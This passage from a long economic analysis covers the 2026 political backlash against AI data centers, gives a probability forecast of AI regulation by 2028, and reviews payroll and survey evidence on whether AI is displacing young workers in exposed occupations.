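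The November midterm elections showed how much voters disliked data centers. Voters favored limiting them in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Democrats also won control of Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centers. All three states have many of them.

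Polls differ on how much this mattered. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that only 1% of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority told exit pollsters that data centers were a top issue. Both results are possible if Buchanan's poll asked for a single deciding issue and the exit poll let people name several important ones. Many voters seem to hold a firm opinion about data centers without choosing a candidate because of it.

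Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records strongly in favor of AI. It is hard to tell whether those records hurt them without knowing how many of the Republicans who won had similar ones. Most of the 13 may have lost because voters were unhappy with the president's party. The best example of an AI issue hurting a candidate is in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham accepted $4.5 million from the AI industry and lost to an opponent whose ads called her "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that groups that spent heavily on pro-AI candidates struggled to win races.

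AI's effect on jobs does not yet clearly divide the parties. Newsweek rated members of Congress on several AI questions and found that the average Republican and Democrat were close on jobs, safety, regulation and national security, but far apart on data centers. Among the public, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Some of that gap may reflect which party held the White House.

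President Trump's position has moved back and forth. In September the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In October he announced a federal task force on superintelligence. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". None of these statements dealt mainly with jobs. Given these shifts, he could sign a popular bill, but his support can't be assumed.

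### Power bills, safety and children

A vote against a data center is weak evidence of anger about jobs. A bookkeeper who lives next to a data center is no more likely to lose work to AI than one who lives a thousand miles away. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes opposition to data centers' water use and heat. Other opponents object to the noise, the loss of land or the effect on power bills.

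The complaints also lead to different laws. The right-hand column of the table is a prediction.

| Complaint | Likely demand | Effect on the AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes jobs | Human approval of AI work, taxes on AI, limits on layoffs | Slows its use in the protected jobs |
| Data centers raise bills or use too much water | Local bans, higher charges for power and water | Small unless many states act |
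| Powerful AI is dangerous | Tests or licenses before release | Delays the most capable models |
| Chatbots harm children | Age checks, limits on companion apps | Almost none |

Charging data centers more for electricity would do little for wages. In the earlier example, an hour of AI work costs $6, of which about 13 cents pays for electricity. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of AI labor by about 2%.

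Limits on construction could matter much more if they spread. If they slowed the growth path used earlier so that AI labor doubled each year after 2026 instead of tripling, it would equal 6% of the world's knowledge workers by the end of 2028 rather than 13.5%. One state could not cause this slowdown alone, and even if the whole United States limited construction, data centers abroad could offset much of the effect.

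Opposition to data centers may still express a broader anger that includes anger about jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a webinar that voters were not angry about one specific thing and felt that the world was "less and less in their control". Mills also reports that Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thought both older distrust of social media companies and AI executives' own warnings about job losses had added to public anxiety. Data centers are a convenient target because a town can refuse to allow one, whereas it cannot stop a company from using AI to answer its phones.

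### A forecast

The migration record suggests that AI will face political resistance whether or not it lowers average wages. Much of that resistance already exists. Over the next two years it will probably be directed mainly at data centers and AI companies, with direct limits on replacing workers coming later. These are rough estimates for the end of 2028.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least five states pass new limits or special charges for data centers | 85% |
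| At least five states pass new laws requiring a person to approve AI work in certain jobs | 65% |
| Congress passes a broad tax or limit on replacing workers with AI | 10% |

The last figure is low because Trump could veto such a law until January 2029, and because broad restrictions usually take time. A government commission recommended limits on immigration in 1911, but Congress did not pass permanent quotas until 1924. A sudden rise in unemployment among office workers would justify a higher figure.

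If AI causes many job losses, whichever party is governing will probably lose votes among exposed workers. Radical parties could gain votes, particularly if they persuade displaced workers to blame immigrants or foreign companies. Comparing voters by occupation should reveal these shifts better than comparing cities.

Several results would count against this forecast. If unemployment rises by 2 percentage points more among office workers than among other workers, but the share of voters who name AI as their main reason for choosing a candidate stays near 1%, then job losses from AI have much less political effect than job losses from imports did. If exposed workers move toward anti-immigrant parties even where those parties support AI, the European experience with robots is a better guide to the politics of AI than the hostility toward AI companies in 2026. If Congress restricts AI labor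 before job losses appear, fear alone was enough to bring restrictions, and forecasts of the AI workforce should assume a much slower inflow.

Towns where developers agree to pay the full cost of power and water offer an earlier test. If opposition there mostly disappears, the 2026 ballot measures were about bills and local resources, but if it stays just as strong, voters were objecting to something else.

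## Testing the predictions against employment data

Economists now have more than three years of employment data since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, enough to check five predictions drawn from the earlier labor inflows. None of the results proves that AI was the cause.

| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Hiring falls before layoffs | Payroll records support it; public data are less clear |
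| Young workers lose out first | Supported, but a general hiring slowdown could look much the same |
| Employment falls before pay | Supported for employees, probably not for freelancers |
| Regional differences stay small | Wrong so far for young workers in exposed jobs; untested for whole regions |
| Close substitutes lose and complements gain | The losses have some support; the gains are small |

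### The payroll evidence

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow full-time employees at firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people at a time. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the same GPT-4 ratings as EIG.

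Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

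An earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), reported a 16% relative decline using data through September 2025. That figure is not directly comparable with the 19% because it is based on comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same company at the same time, which removes the effect of anything that changed hiring across the whole company. The 19% is not adjusted in this way, and on that simpler measure the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

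After the economists improved how they match job titles to occupations, the within-company estimates still pointed to a decline but became more sensitive to technical choices. In a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

Education is a bigger problem. In every occupation in the least exposed group, at most 35% of workers are college graduates, so comparing occupations by exposure partly compares them by education. Without controls, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the relative decline to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the adjustment reduces the decline from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

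The smaller, adjusted estimates are more accurate if something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as lost schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in college, the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. Borjas made a similar argument about adjusting for race in Miami.

Exposed occupations had also followed a different path before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in them rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell back to its old level by November 2022. It has since fallen another 17 or 18 points, which the end of a pandemic boom alone would not explain.

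The 19% figure probably overstates the national gap. A large government survey shows a gap of only 2 points between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. The two sources have closely matching results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health care and public administration.

The timing also doesn't fit AI well. On the growth path used earlier, AI labor nearly tripled between July 2025 and June 2026, but the payroll gap widened only from 15% to 19%. Employers may have cut hiring because they expected better AI, or something else may have caused much of the early gap. The timing in public survey data fits AI better. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, estimate a relative decline of only about 2% through June 2025, then 12% from July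 2025 to September 2026. But this evidence is fragile, because the 12% shrinks to 2% when every combination of occupation, state and month gets equal weight.

### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for harm from AI in unemployment rates instead. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. This group's unemployment rate is normally nearly two percentage points higher in summer, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years.

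They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, which added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but did not reveal a significant increase in 2026.

Both findings can be true because one measures jobs in certain occupations and the other measures how many people are without work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 work in other occupations, and five move from the exposed occupations to the others. Employment is now 95 in the exposed occupations and 105 in the others, a gap of nearly 10%, but nobody is unemployed.

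In the payroll data, about 570 of every 1,000 young workers had jobs exposed to AI in 2022. The number of those jobs then fell by 11%, or about 63, while other jobs grew by about 43, for a net loss of about 20. Even if all 20 people were unemployed, the group's unemployment rate would rise by only about two percentage points. If half of them went to graduate school or stopped looking for work, it would rise by about one.

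Meng and Chen estimate that unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations rose by only 0.1 percentage points more than expected from the comparison groups, a change that a survey could easily miss. The 95% interval runs from about −1.3 to +1.5 points.

Graduates' position had also worsened before 2026. Zahn (2026), in *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, cites New York Fed figures that put unemployment at 5.6% for recent graduates and 4.2% for all workers. Four years earlier, the two rates were nearly identical. Comparing one summer with the previous four detects a sudden jump better than a slow deterioration.

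The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment also rose for young people without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the main cause. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree.

According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, unemployment has risen no faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. But government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never found work as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer, so this comparison misses many of the people a hiring slowdown would hurt.

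### Hiring, layoffs and age

The gap in the payroll records comes from hiring, as it did in the German border towns. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed for nearly everyone. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, whereas mass layoffs would have produced the opposite pattern.

Government records show the same pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found that the most exposed industries hired fewer 22-to-24-year-olds immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that employment in this age group was 12% lower ten quarters later. The immediate drop is a reason for caution about attributing the decline to AI, since ChatGPT could replace little paid work in late 2022. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research in which junior employment fell relative to senior employment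 at companies that adopted AI, mainly because they hired fewer juniors.

Meng and Chen show that the result depends on how researchers treat very short jobs. If they count every hire and departure, departures account for about 80% of young workers' relative decline. If they leave out people who started and left within the same quarter, hiring accounts for about 60%. Departures include people who quit, so neither figure measures layoffs.

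The age pattern is clearer. In the survey data, the relative decline is about 12% at ages 22 to 25, 8% at ages 26 to 29 and close to zero at ages 30 to 34. Workers over 50 lost the most jobs in the German border towns, but American payrolls show no gap for that age group, so the German evidence on age has been a poor guide to AI so far.

A general hiring slowdown could produce much of this pattern without any AI. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year. A company that stopped hiring would therefore have about 25% fewer workers in that age group after a year without dismissing anyone, while its middle-aged workforce would hardly change. If office employers cut hiring more than others did, AI would appear to be replacing young people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same gap appears among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require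 a degree, where normal hiring patterns differ less between exposed and other work.

Meng and Chen also compare the recent decline with what happened after the 2001 and 2008 recessions. The table converts their estimates to percentages.

| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
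| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative change for young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The relative loss is nearly the same in all three periods, so it is not a unique sign of AI. But the latest decline happened without a recession, and older workers in exposed industries did not lose jobs this time, although their small gain is uncertain. An ordinary downturn therefore does not fully explain the latest decline.

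### Employees' pay and freelancers' pay

Base pay has barely responded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in pay trends by age or exposure. Among people who stayed at the same company, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small and not limited to young workers. Tucker also finds slightly slower earnings growth for young workers in exposed industries.

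In Meng and Chen's data, the relative loss is about 3% for new hires' earnings and 16% for employment, a ratio similar to the one in the German border towns. The earnings estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. ADP's measure of base pay also leaves out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations that AI can affect.

Inflation has also lowered real pay. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that hourly wages rose by 3% over a year in which prices rose by about 3.7%. That loss affected workers in general, so comparing exposed occupations with others would show only whether exposed workers lost more.

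Online freelance markets are a better test of what happens when pay can change quickly, because clients buy one task at a time, have no employment contracts to honor, and can switch to AI the day a new model comes out. The January 2026 paper *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* cites freelance-market data as one sign of growing pressure on entry-level professional work.

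An early study by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in affected kinds of work got about 2% fewer jobs per month and earned about 5% less. Earnings per job therefore fell by about 3%, more than the number of jobs did. Some of that fall may reflect smaller jobs rather than lower rates. Still, it fits the idea that employees' pay has held up because their wages are rigid, not because AI leaves the value of their work unchanged. The study covers much weaker AI than clients can buy today, so its numbers are a poor guide to current losses.

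### What workers report

Surveys of workers are better at measuring beliefs than at measuring job losses. Slashdot's *Is AI Really to Blame for High Unemployment Among Recent Graduates?* (2026) reports an April survey by the job site ZipRecruiter in which 47% of recent graduates thought AI had already affected hiring in their field. Most rejected applicants never learn why an employer turned them down, or whether it filled the job. Researchers would learn more by asking people who had lost a job which tasks their former employer now gives to AI, then checking the answers with the employer.

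Employers' explanations for hiring freezes and layoffs are not reliable either. Brookings warns that companies have an incentive to attribute them to AI, because chief executives would rather announce an AI strategy than admit they hired too many people.

### Places and types of work

Regional differences have been large among young workers, contrary to the forecast that they would be small. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. These declines vary much more between regions than the number of exposed jobs does. Employers' use of AI may explain part of the difference, since employment fell by about 19% in the states where people use Anthropic's Claude most. The West also has many technology companies that expanded quickly during the pandemic.

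The effect on whole regions could still be similar. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them have exposed jobs. Even if employment in all those jobs fell at the rates above, the West would lose about 1.2% of its total employment and the South about 0.4%. Such a small difference would be hard to separate from everything else that affects a regional economy.

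To test whether workers lose when AI substitutes for them and gain when it complements them, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Some users hand over a whole task, while others use Claude to help with their own work. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment grew by about 10 percentage points less for workers aged 22 to 25 and 4 points less for those aged 26 to 30. Where using Claude for help was more common, employment grew by about 2 points more for workers aged 41 to 49, but there was no clear gain for young workers.

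This is some of the best evidence that AI contributes to the gap, because neither higher interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this combination of age and type of use. But Meng and Chen found no clear difference between the two types of use in public data. Conversations with one company's AI may also be a poor measure of what employers automate.

### What AI could replace at one office

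Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017. The council had about 35 staff, including roughly ten senior economists and ten junior staff. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did.

Furman had been a junior staffer there in the 1990s, tracking economic data and drafting memos, reports and speeches. He thinks AI under the direction of senior colleagues could do 95% of that job. It could not do the chair's job, which was mostly attending meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress.

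In this account, the type of task matters more than seniority. Furman thinks some senior economists at the council are more replaceable than junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, who spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions. An exposure score based on occupation would miss this difference. If Furman is right, young workers may have lost out first mainly because they do more of the writing and analysis, and experience will not protect older people who do the same work.

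Furman estimates what AI could do, but employment data would show no displacement until someone cut the staff. He also distinguishes reproducing the council's past work from deciding what it should do next. Cutting junior posts would remove the jobs in which future senior economists learn, and the harm from that lost training would not appear in employment data for years.

### How these tests can go wrong

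The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brookings cites research showing that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall during those eight months. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative losses through mid-2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their results barely change when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But they measure that sensitivity from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods, so they may have missed some of the effect on office work.

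Remote work, rather than AI, may explain the decline in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming argues that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT and that remote work is the more likely cause. A New York Fed analysis found that companies are less willing to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. In the payroll data, however, adjusting for remote work only reduces the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 to 15 points. Fairlie and Wu do find some evidence linking graduates' unemployment in 2026 to the availability of remote work.

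Overhiring during the pandemic probably explains some job losses at technology companies, but the national gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude those companies or all computer occupations.

Falling immigration could widen the gap. If restaurants and building firms cannot find enough immigrants, they may hire more young Americans, which would raise employment in the less exposed comparison group. Falling immigration would also hold down unemployment and hide some of the harm from AI. Rainey reports that the US labor force shrank by 1 million in the year to November 2026. The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% because people left the labor force. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

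The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* compares several explanations for the rise in youth unemployment, including weaker demand for labor, demand for AI skills and a smaller foreign-born population. According to Higher Ed Dive, the researchers estimate that growing demand for AI skills accounts for about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24. This is not an estimate of displacement, because demand for those skills can rise without AI replacing anyone.

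Estimates based on old exposure scores are likely to understate job losses. The GPT-4 ratings predate AI agents that can work for hours, so some occupations in the "less exposed" comparison group are now highly exposed. Suppose AI lowers employment by 20% in exposed occupations, but 30% of the comparison group is exposed too. Employment in the comparison group then falls by 6%, and the measured gap is about 15% instead of 20%.

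AI can affect every group of workers, including any used for comparison. People who cannot find office jobs may take other work, which raises employment in the comparison group and exaggerates the gap between that group and office workers. The gap also leaves out any fall in hiring that affects every occupation equally. Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't can also mislead, because growing or struggling companies may be more likely to adopt it.

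### Predictions that need more time

Researchers cannot yet tell whether employees' pay will fall later, as the theory of rigid wages predicts. The prediction about large layoffs is also untested, because no broad occupational group in the payroll data has lost more than a tenth of its workers in a year. No one has observed wages recovering either, since the supply of AI labor is still growing.

The next few years should show whether young people have lost their chance at these careers or only had to wait. People who were 22 to 25 in 2023 will be 26 to 29 in 2027. If employers hire them later, the gap at those ages should stay small. If they remain shut out, the gap should reach people about one year older each year, even if AI does not improve. A faster spread would suggest that AI is learning to do the jobs of more experienced workers.
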